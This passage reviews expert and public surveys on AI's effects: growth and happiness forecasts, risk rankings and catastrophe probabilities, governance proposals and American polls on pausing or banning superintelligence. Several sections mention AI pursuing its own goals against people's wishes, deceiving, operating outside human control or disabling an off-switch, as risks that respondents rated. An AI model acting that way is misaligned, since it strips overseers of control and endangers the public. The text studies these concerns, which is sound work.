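The median expert in LEAP's tenth wave expects that, if AI progress is rapid by 2030, advanced economies will grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by about 6%, roughly their rate in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that workers in poorer ones could no longer move from farming into factory work.

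Growth figures don't measure everything people get from AI, so panellists also estimated how much American chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters put this at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Some noted that a minority of heavy users would account for much of the average.

Panellists expected hardly any change in happiness. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.6 or lower, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Panellists often noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. Others thought that few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

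The average happiness score could stay flat even if AI improves people's lives. The top of the ladder stands for the best life a respondent can imagine for herself, so if AI raises her idea of what is possible, she may live better and still choose the same step. The forecasts also cover different populations, with the extra years of life predicted for Americans and the happiness score for the whole world. Most people live in countries where experts expect AI to add less to growth.

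### Who gets asked about AGI?

People who use or staff public services are seldom asked about AGI. Elon's 2023 survey included three questions about it: whether scientists would agree by 2040 that it exists, how respondents felt about progress towards it, and whether it could threaten humanity's existence. On the first, 45% of the experts thought agreement likely and 49% unlikely. The researchers put these questions only to experts, and none concerned hospitals, schools or government offices. The Millennium Project's 22 opening questions did not directly cover public services either.

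Surveys about health care have mostly dealt with AI in general or with narrow AI. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey, asked health data specialists about machine learning. Most respondents to *Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine* were professors or researchers. Other surveys have asked people who treat patients. *Physician perceptions of artificial intelligence in Northern Italy healthcare* (Torricelli, Torricelli and colleagues, 2025) asked 362 hospital doctors about AI's clinical, ethical and employment effects, but not about AGI.

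A general question about AI's impact may not be enough to learn what respondents expect. *AI Literacy and Training Needs Among French Midwifery Students* reports that 86.8% of 190 students thought AI would have a positive impact on medical practice during their careers. In interviews, however, students struggled to say how it would change a midwife's daily work.

Researchers can ask about human-level abilities without using the term AGI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. They asked a similar question about teachers, and whether people would prefer an AI system to a human in each role. But they were studying how descriptions of AI affect opinions, and did not specifically recruit patients, doctors or teachers.

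A survey of a welfare office's staff and claimants could use the same approach, and both groups could answer from experience. Its organisers could ask them to suppose that AI decides housing-benefit claims more accurately than an experienced officer and at a tenth of the cost. They could then ask which claims a person should still decide, who should hear appeals, and what should happen to someone who cannot explain her situation to a machine.

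## Which risks do respondents put first?

AI specialists and national security officials both rank weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top. The order of the other risks depends on who answers and on how the organisers turn the answers into a ranking. The most detailed evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered AI in general, not AGI, over the five years to 2030.

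### 272 experts rate 24 risks

To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people, some of them nominated by colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or an open self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer to rate AI's risks may be more worried than other experts. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe. Only nine people said they worked at a company building the most advanced models.

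The 24 risks come from a catalogue based on 74 earlier lists. They fall into seven groups: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, unhealthy reliance on AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of the AI systems themselves. The last group includes both unreliable software and AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the organisers showed participants histograms of the group's ratings, along with other people's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The organisers also filled in each participant's previous answers, which the participant could then revise.

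For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They first assumed "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments would add no new safeguards. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
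| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether by misuse or by accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

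The order within this table means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the ratings come from different groups: 120 experts for dangerous capabilities, 68 for competitive dynamics and 34 for environmental harm. If people who study a risk tend to worry about it more, every rating may be too high, some by more than others.

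The whole panel was also asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left out even the most popular choice, so the panel did not agree on a top priority.

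### What counts as a catastrophe?

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". But the survey's definition of a catastrophe covered not only more than a million deaths but also outcomes that need not kill anyone, such as $100 billion in financial losses, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy.

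Saeri and colleagues defined the levels for ten types of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, experts were to use the highest level that any of the ten reached. An expert who expected a $100 billion cyberattack and no deaths therefore had to rate it catastrophic. Saeri's team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

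Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for a combined estimate and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

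MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, points out that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a fair reason for concern, but it relies heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. The full paper describes them as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. A dam inspector can check such a threshold against a long record of how often dams fail, but there is no comparable record for AI that seeks power.

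### Likelihood, severity or both?

The same estimates can produce several rankings. The table shows three invented risks, with the chance that each will happen within five years and the loss if it does. The last column gives the score each would receive under the Delphi survey's method.

| Invented risk | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss | Delphi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a wave of scams with cloned voices | 90% | $50 million | $45 million | 2.80 |
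| B: a failure of hospital computer systems | 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion | 1.60 |
| C: a collapse of the payment system | 0.5% | $150 billion | $750 million | 1.02 |

The risks rank A, B, C by likelihood, C, B, A by severity, and B, C, A by likelihood multiplied by severity. Someone who wants to reduce the number of victims next year might start with the scams (A), while a finance ministry that could not survive a payment collapse (C) might start with that, however unlikely it is. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the average loss, which suits an insurer who covers many such risks and can absorb a bad year.

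The Delphi survey's average severity also combines severity with likelihood. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it multiplies each level's number, from 1 to 5, by that level's probability and adds up the results. Risk A has a 90% chance of a $50 million loss, which is level 3. If the alternative is no loss (level 1), it scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The payment collapse costs 3,000 times as much but is only two levels higher. This method therefore ranks the three risks in the same order as likelihood alone, and it tends to rank risks that are likely to do moderate or serious harm above unlikely disasters.

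This helps to explain how false information made the top five despite a relatively low chance of catastrophe. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, mostly caused by data centres and hardware. The chance for AI that pursues its own goals was about the same. If Saeri and colleagues had ranked the risks by chance of catastrophe, false information would not have made the top five.

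The order also depends on how much the experts expect people to do about each risk. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. Their estimate for environmental harm fell only to 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" followed at 11% each. However, each expert had to imagine the safeguards, and some probably imagined much stronger ones than others.

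### Who is exposed, and who is responsible?

Experts also rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 for their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility. General-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, which include governments, regulators and standards organisations, received 4 or 5 for responsibility across most risks.

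"Responsible" combined three ideas: who ought to act, who has the skills to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. These can be different people. A regulator may have a duty to prevent AI-enabled fraud without having caused any of it or employing anyone who can detect it. A single rating doesn't show which meaning an expert had in mind, so an expert who rated governments highly could have been praising their abilities or criticizing their inaction.

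It is normal for the people at risk to be different from the people in charge. Airline passengers, for example, do not inspect engines. Saeri and colleagues argue that in aviation, enforceable standards and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers, whereas similar arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Respondents gave the companies that build data centres and supply computing power low vulnerability ratings and assigned them comparatively little responsibility, even though the whole industry depends on them.

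Of 14 sectors of the economy, experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They also rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Arts and entertainment were among the least vulnerable, even though many artists fear being replaced. Their low rating is partly due to the classification, which puts publishing, film and broadcasting under information. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the analysis.

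### Forecasts of large and small disasters

LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used stricter definitions. Panellists estimated the probability of a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi survey's death threshold. The table gives the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

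| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

As in LEAP's tenth wave, the scenarios describe AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if that progress is rapid. The institute also calculated what share of each panellist's total risk estimate came from AI. The median expert's share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some panellists thought AI would be so entangled with everything else that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others still saw large dangers that have little to do with AI.

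The groups differed sharply over the likelihood of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031.

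Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The two surveys had the same financial threshold, and the Delphi panel could also count political collapse or mass surveillance. Even so, LEAP's experts appear to be much less alarmed about the next five years. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but estimates of 2% and 20% would also be consistent by that standard.

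Cybercrime is easier to measure. Americans reported cybercrime losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. Even if losses stayed at the 2025 level, they would total about $105 billion over five years. An expert in the Delphi survey who added up losses this way and attributed nearly all of them to AI would count ordinary fraud as a catastrophe.

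Panellists also forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. The more pessimistic panellists argued that AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression more effective.

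### What worries national security practitioners?

Officials see many of the same dangers from the point of view of a state with enemies. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The organisers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and offered $150 for completing the survey. The respondents were therefore experienced but not representative, and probably more interested in AI risk than most of their colleagues.

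Seventy-two percent of respondents chose adversarial misuse, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, as one of the top three threats from AI to US national security. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with 39% each. The organisers did not randomise the order of the options, which may have favoured those near the top of the list.

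Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, so most of them thought this less likely than not, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. At the survey's launch, however, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen, as quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

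Most respondents also did not equate losing control of AI with disaster. While 87% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, only one in four gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Many must expect a loss of control that people could survive, and perhaps reverse.

Of the survey respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% gave an estimate at or above that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their own limit, but the 61% includes people whose estimate equalled their limit, such as someone who estimated a 1% risk and was willing to accept 1%.

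The Future of Life Institute supported both this survey and the Millennium Project's study. It campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The surveys in this section also have some contributors in common. Tkeshelashvili is one of the Delphi paper's many authors, and two of her co-authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Most of the respondents were different, but the three surveys may agree partly because they framed their questions in a similar way.

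### How the orders compare

The table shows what each group put first when asked to choose among risks or causes. LEAP's forecasters considered an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| | Delphi experts | Security practitioners | LEAP forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Three risks of most concern | Top three threats to US national security | Most likely causes of a harm event |
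| First | Weapons and cyberattacks | Adversarial misuse | Errors in critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks |
| Next | Power centralisation | Disinformation | Military systems |
| Then | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Flaws in AI systems, and people ceding agency | Transport accidents, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon |

Forecasters and practitioners differ most clearly over accidents. Forecasters expected errors in infrastructure to be among the most likely causes of a disaster and put deliberate weaponisation in a lower tier, while practitioners put hostile use first. Both can be right, because a faulty power-grid controller may be more likely to kill 50 people, but an enemy with a new pathogen could kill far more. The wording of the question also matters, because asking about threats to national security prompts people to think of adversaries and gives them little reason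 to name inequality or the power of American technology companies.

How the public ranks the risks is harder to establish. LEAP's public panel thought a large AI disaster was much less likely than the experts did. Yet in the previous wave, the public was less likely than the experts to expect AI to be good for the country. Both results make sense if people worry less about sudden disasters than about gradual losses, and in other polls, Americans have said they are anxious about jobs and relationships. But people who say they are anxious about jobs in a poll about the economy would not necessarily rank unemployment above cyberattacks. Pollsters could find out by asking a representative sample to do the Delphi survey's simplest task, which is to choose three of the 24 risks.

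### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Ranking risks matters because attention and money are limited. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one paper that calls for making research on catastrophe from superintelligence a significant priority and another that calls for putting resources into other AI risks first. Catastrophic risks could crowd out other concerns because even a small chance of catastrophe can imply many deaths. LEAP's lowest estimate, a 0.08% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030, implies an average of 640,000 deaths. Few present harms from AI could match that figure, and if the estimate were ten times too high, no one could prove it.

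AI is already harming people. One of the Delphi experts wrote that governments were using it to discriminate against minorities such as the Uyghurs, and expected biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year. Losses spread over thousands of rejected applications would not count as the kind of event LEAP asked about, so a government that planned only for such events could miss this harm.

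One reply is that the same safeguards can often reduce both kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so restrictions on the model can reduce all three. Such restrictions work well against misuse but less well against unemployment or unequal access to AI's benefits, which can result from a model doing what its customers want.

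Present and extreme harms may also be connected. In Wood's 2023 survey, Transpolitica asked for the probability that an AI incident would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. William Marshall thought such deaths were more likely to come from wars and upheaval caused by economic disruption than directly from AI. If he is right, helping people who lose their jobs also makes a catastrophe less likely. But Tony Czarnecki thought an AGI that escaped control without human values would almost certainly cause extinction, which unemployment benefits would not prevent. Tim Pendry considered the prospect of a billion deaths in ten years "excessively alarmist".

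Wood, by contrast, thought that most public discussion focused too much on today's AI and neglected the potentially much larger issues raised by AGI. The Delphi panel's choices suggest that people can keep both in mind, since disinformation and dangerous capabilities were both among its five most common concerns. However, the experts had a list that gave all 24 risks equal space. In a legislature, a bill on biased hiring may have to compete with one on biological weapons for debating time.

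## Which rules and safeguards do respondents want?

Specialists and the public both want powerful AI to stay under human control, above all through an off-switch that the AI cannot disable. They agree much less about who should enforce such rules. In polls of American voters, support for halting development ranges from about a fifth to two-thirds, depending largely on the alternative the pollster offers.

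### The Millennium Project's 41 proposals

The longest list of rules comes from the second phase of the Millennium Project's study, the real-time Delphi of late 2023. Participants gave each of 41 proposals for governing non-military AGI a score out of 10. The Millennium Project reports the percentage of respondents who gave each proposal a 9 or a 10. The table shows the most and least popular proposals and some from the middle.

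| Proposal | Share giving it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| An AGI must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
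| The UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| Developers must prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international principles and standards | 50% |
| Unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties | 47% |
| Random access to AGI code for the UN agency | 40% |
| National licences that act as a label of trust | 39% |
| Power to intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
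| Users must keep a log of their AGI use | 33% |
| UN governance software in every AGI | 33% |
| Continuous auditing through software embedded in the AGI | 29% |
| A capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| Learning from how weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% |

Most of the proposals ranked near the top limit what an AGI may do, while many near the bottom would let someone check whether it complies. One participant scored the limits on behaviour higher because they were clear and applied strictly to the AGI itself. Fewer than half of respondents gave inspections or access to code a top score, though a rule against disabling the off-switch is of little use unless someone tests whether a system obeys it.

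The Millennium Project's method ranks proposals by the share of respondents who score them 9 or 10, so an 8 counts the same as a 1. Suppose ten people score two proposals. Three give the first a 10 and seven give it an 8, for an average of 8.6. Four give the second a 9 and six give it a 1, for an average of 4.2. The method would rank the second proposal higher, by 40% to 30%, although most people dislike it.

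Some participants scored proposals just below the threshold. One gave two proposals an 8 because they doubted the UN could carry them out. Participants also used the same scale to express quite different judgements. In another comment, a participant explained giving a 10 to monitoring early signs of superintelligence mostly to get people to discuss it. Turoff's policy Delphi avoids some of this confusion by asking separately whether an option is desirable and whether it is feasible.

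The low score for weapons treaties is odd, because learning from them would take very little effort. Participants may have thought the treaties had failed. Some may not have recognised them, since the proposal referred to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties only as NPT, CWC and BWC. More than twice as many respondents (60%) gave a top score to making AGI respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which one participant dismissed as a plot device that Asimov himself parodied. 31% gave a top score even to an item labelled only "Others".

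Support also varied with wording. The proposal that an AGI identify itself as AI got top scores from 74% of respondents, but a similar proposal that it label its output got them from only 60%. The Millennium Project does not report how many people rated any of these proposals, so small gaps between them mean little.

### Off-switches, logs and proof of alignment

Even the off-switch worried some participants. Turning off an AGI that runs a health service could endanger lives, and someone could press the switch by mistake or use it as a weapon. One participant suggested switching off individual modules instead of the whole system. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but engineers would need to be able to tell which module is at fault.

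The usage log divided people more sharply. Supporters compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder, which made crashes much easier to explain. A log could likewise reveal an intrusion or show why an AGI had exceeded its limits. Critics said the log would make privacy violations easy and asked which organisation would receive all the data. A log of AGI use could include someone's medical questions and private letters, whereas a flight recorder covers a few hours of a pilot's work. Nobody in the published comments proposed the compromise of keeping logs only for high-risk uses.

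The hardest objection concerned alignment, or whether an AGI's goals match human values. A participant pointed out that we cannot prove this even about other people. Another argued that outsiders can never evaluate what an idea means inside a mind, so regulators can judge an AGI only by its actions. A more practical reply was to start with "red lines" for plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and to require formal proof that a system will not cross them. This is a narrower task than proving good values, and regulators from different cultures could more easily agree on it. Formal proof would still be difficult for an AGI, which by the Millennium Project's definition can rewrite its own code.

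### A UN agency or an AGI that nobody owns?

The first six questions assumed that a UN agency would certify national licences. Participants judged only afterwards whether such an agency, or any of four other models, would work. One of the four was a "TransInstitution", a body of governments, businesses, academics and campaign groups that would use narrow AI systems to monitor whether AGIs follow the rules. The table gives the number of people who chose each rating.

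| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Total | Published share, high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution working with narrow AI | 90 | 54 | 35 | 179 | 51% |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks for other international bodies | 85 | 54 | 45 | 184 | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 | 57 | 46 | 187 | 45% |
| Most powerful chips in internationally supervised centres | 75 | 41 | 64 | 180 | 42% |
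| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 | 63 | 49 | 190 | 41% |

Two of the published shares are slightly too high because the team added percentages it had already rounded. The exact figures are 50.3% for the TransInstitution and 46.2% for the UN agency. Barely half of respondents expected even the leading model to be effective. The last two models have almost the same published share, but the supervised chip centres received many more low ratings.

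A central agency and an AGI that nobody owns received 85 and 84 favourable ratings, although the two models seem like opposites. Participants rated each model separately, so the same totals could come from two opposed groups of about 85 people each or from one group of about 85 who liked both. The ratings also measure how effective participants thought each model would be, not whether they wanted it. Several people commented that decentralised development would happen anyway, which does not mean they recommended it.

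The two models may be compatible, since a UN agency could oversee decentralised systems. The proposal that it should be able to govern both centralised and decentralised systems received a top score from 47% of respondents. One critic of the ownerless model objected that nobody is accountable without an owner. Another feared a class divide between many open, trustworthy AGIs with no individual power and numerous very powerful corporate or government ones.

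Many participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They pointed to its record on land mines, nuclear proliferation and greenhouse gases, and one added that inspectors can at least see a physical weapon. Others thought enforcement impossible as long as people may own powerful computers. Supporters offered several answers:

- Countries could license, inspect and punish developers themselves while the UN coordinates their rules, as happens in aviation.
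- Developers who accept monitoring could receive early access to the most advanced chips, because compulsory registration would drive some projects underground.
- An international body could award a certificate that investors and company boards would insist on.

These answers are fairly convincing for companies that want to sell a product openly. They do little to restrain armies, and the licensing proposals covered only non-military systems. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case such an agency would have no authority over it.

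Wood's respondents had a similar argument in his second survey of 2023. On Transpolitica, Jonathan Clare proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Jenina Bas thought countries could not reach a true agreement on AI, just as they had not reached one on climate change. Tony Czarnecki wanted democratic countries to build a single superintelligence in one shared centre, since nobody could monitor dozens of dispersed projects. Tim Pendry expected any agreement to be mostly rhetorical but thought it would gain time. His modest defence holds up against most of the objections about enforcement, because an agreement that some developers evade can still slow others down.

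### What specialists wanted from AI companies in 2023

Specialists agreed with each other far more readily when a survey asked what companies should do. In April and May 2023, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety practices, and 51 of the experts replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *New Survey* that an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed.

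In GovAI's survey, 98% of respondents agreed with each of seven practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, and hiring outside auditors and "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. This figure is not comparable with the Delphi's 75% for the off-switch, because it includes people who only "somewhat" agreed.

GovAI's full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), suggests that abstract wording may have raised agreement. One statement called for "appropriate safety restrictions", which hardly anyone could oppose. Another said that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". People could agree with this whether they would pause over a model that writes convincing scams or only over one that designs new viruses. Respondents also answered quickly, taking a median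 of 11 minutes for the whole survey, or about 15 seconds a statement.

Four of the five practices with the least agreement would require a company to involve rivals, governments or the people it might harm. On a scale from −2 to 2, notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.4, compared with 1.9 for assessing risks before release. Letting competitors' researchers examine a model averaged 0.7, while notifying a government and notifying people the model would harm each averaged 0.9. The fifth practice, not releasing models much more capable than any existing one, averaged 0.6.

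Employees of AI companies agreed more strongly with the proposed practices on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36), even though the companies would bear the cost. This may be because GovAI took some of the practices from what companies already did or planned to do, and because the survey asked what companies should do without saying that a law would compel them.

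### Slow down, regulate or ban?

Most public polls have asked about "AI" or superintelligence rather than AGI. All seven polls in the next table are American, and some came from organisations with a position on the issue. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute and presented the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute released the poll alongside a call it organised for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A year later the firm published a survey of 1,000 registered voters, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

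The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports on a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by the polling firm Data for Progress but does not name a sponsor.

Research organisations and a university ran the remaining polls under their own names. Two are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The third is a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The table quotes or paraphrases the questions as these sources report them.

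| Poll | What respondents chose or supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI technology in the US "is developing too quickly" | 64% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, same question | Slow down | 47% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI should "never be developed" | 30% |
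| Future of Life Institute, same question | Develop it "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 34% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Oppose "companies building superintelligent AI" | 58% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | "temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit the development of superintelligent programs" | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% |
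| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The last two rows help explain the others. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they would support a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for the ban was 42 percentage points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. When the choice was between standards and no regulation, voters preferred standards by 78% to 8%. The institute concludes that voters who support the ban seem to be rejecting unregulated AI more than demanding prohibition.

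This makes the 68% in the Data for Progress poll hard to interpret. Respondents could only support or oppose a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Some supporters might have preferred licensing if the pollster had offered it, and others may have wanted only the pause or only the permanent ban. When Quinnipiac offered four options about pace, more people chose slowing down than stopping, which agrees with the conclusion CBS News drew from its own poll that month.

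Support for standards can overlap with support for a ban. The AI Policy Institute also found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If nobody can demonstrate control, that condition amounts to a ban. A voter could therefore reject a ban on everything more powerful than today's systems and still support one on superintelligence, perhaps without thinking of it as a ban.

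The Future of Life Institute's poll, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), comes closest to separating AGI from superintelligence. It described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and can learn new skills. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the poll, 17% of respondents wanted expert-level AI never to exist, and 40% wanted to halt its development until someone proves it safe and controllable. The share answering "never" rose to 30% for superhuman AI.

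The descriptions may have contributed to this increase. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The text also mentioned "enormous benefits". Some explanation is necessary when few people have thought about the distinction, but it means the results describe opinion after a short briefing.

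The same poll has the same problem as the Delphi's five models, because respondents judged several approaches separately and could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. Among people who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was their most popular approach.

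Support for human control is more consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off-switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The question did not specify who would control the switch or the downsides of turning off a widely used system. Quinnipiac's question did mention a downside, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Labow reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

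Americans are less united about international rules than about safety tests. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it, while 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators second. The companies developing it came fourth overall, but first among the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

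## Do people change their minds between stages?

Specialists and superforecasters mostly keep their views about AI's long-run effects, even after months of arguing with people who disagree. Members of the public who spend a weekend discussing rules for chatbots change their minds about some of those rules. In both cases, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from feedback.

### LEAP asks the same question twice

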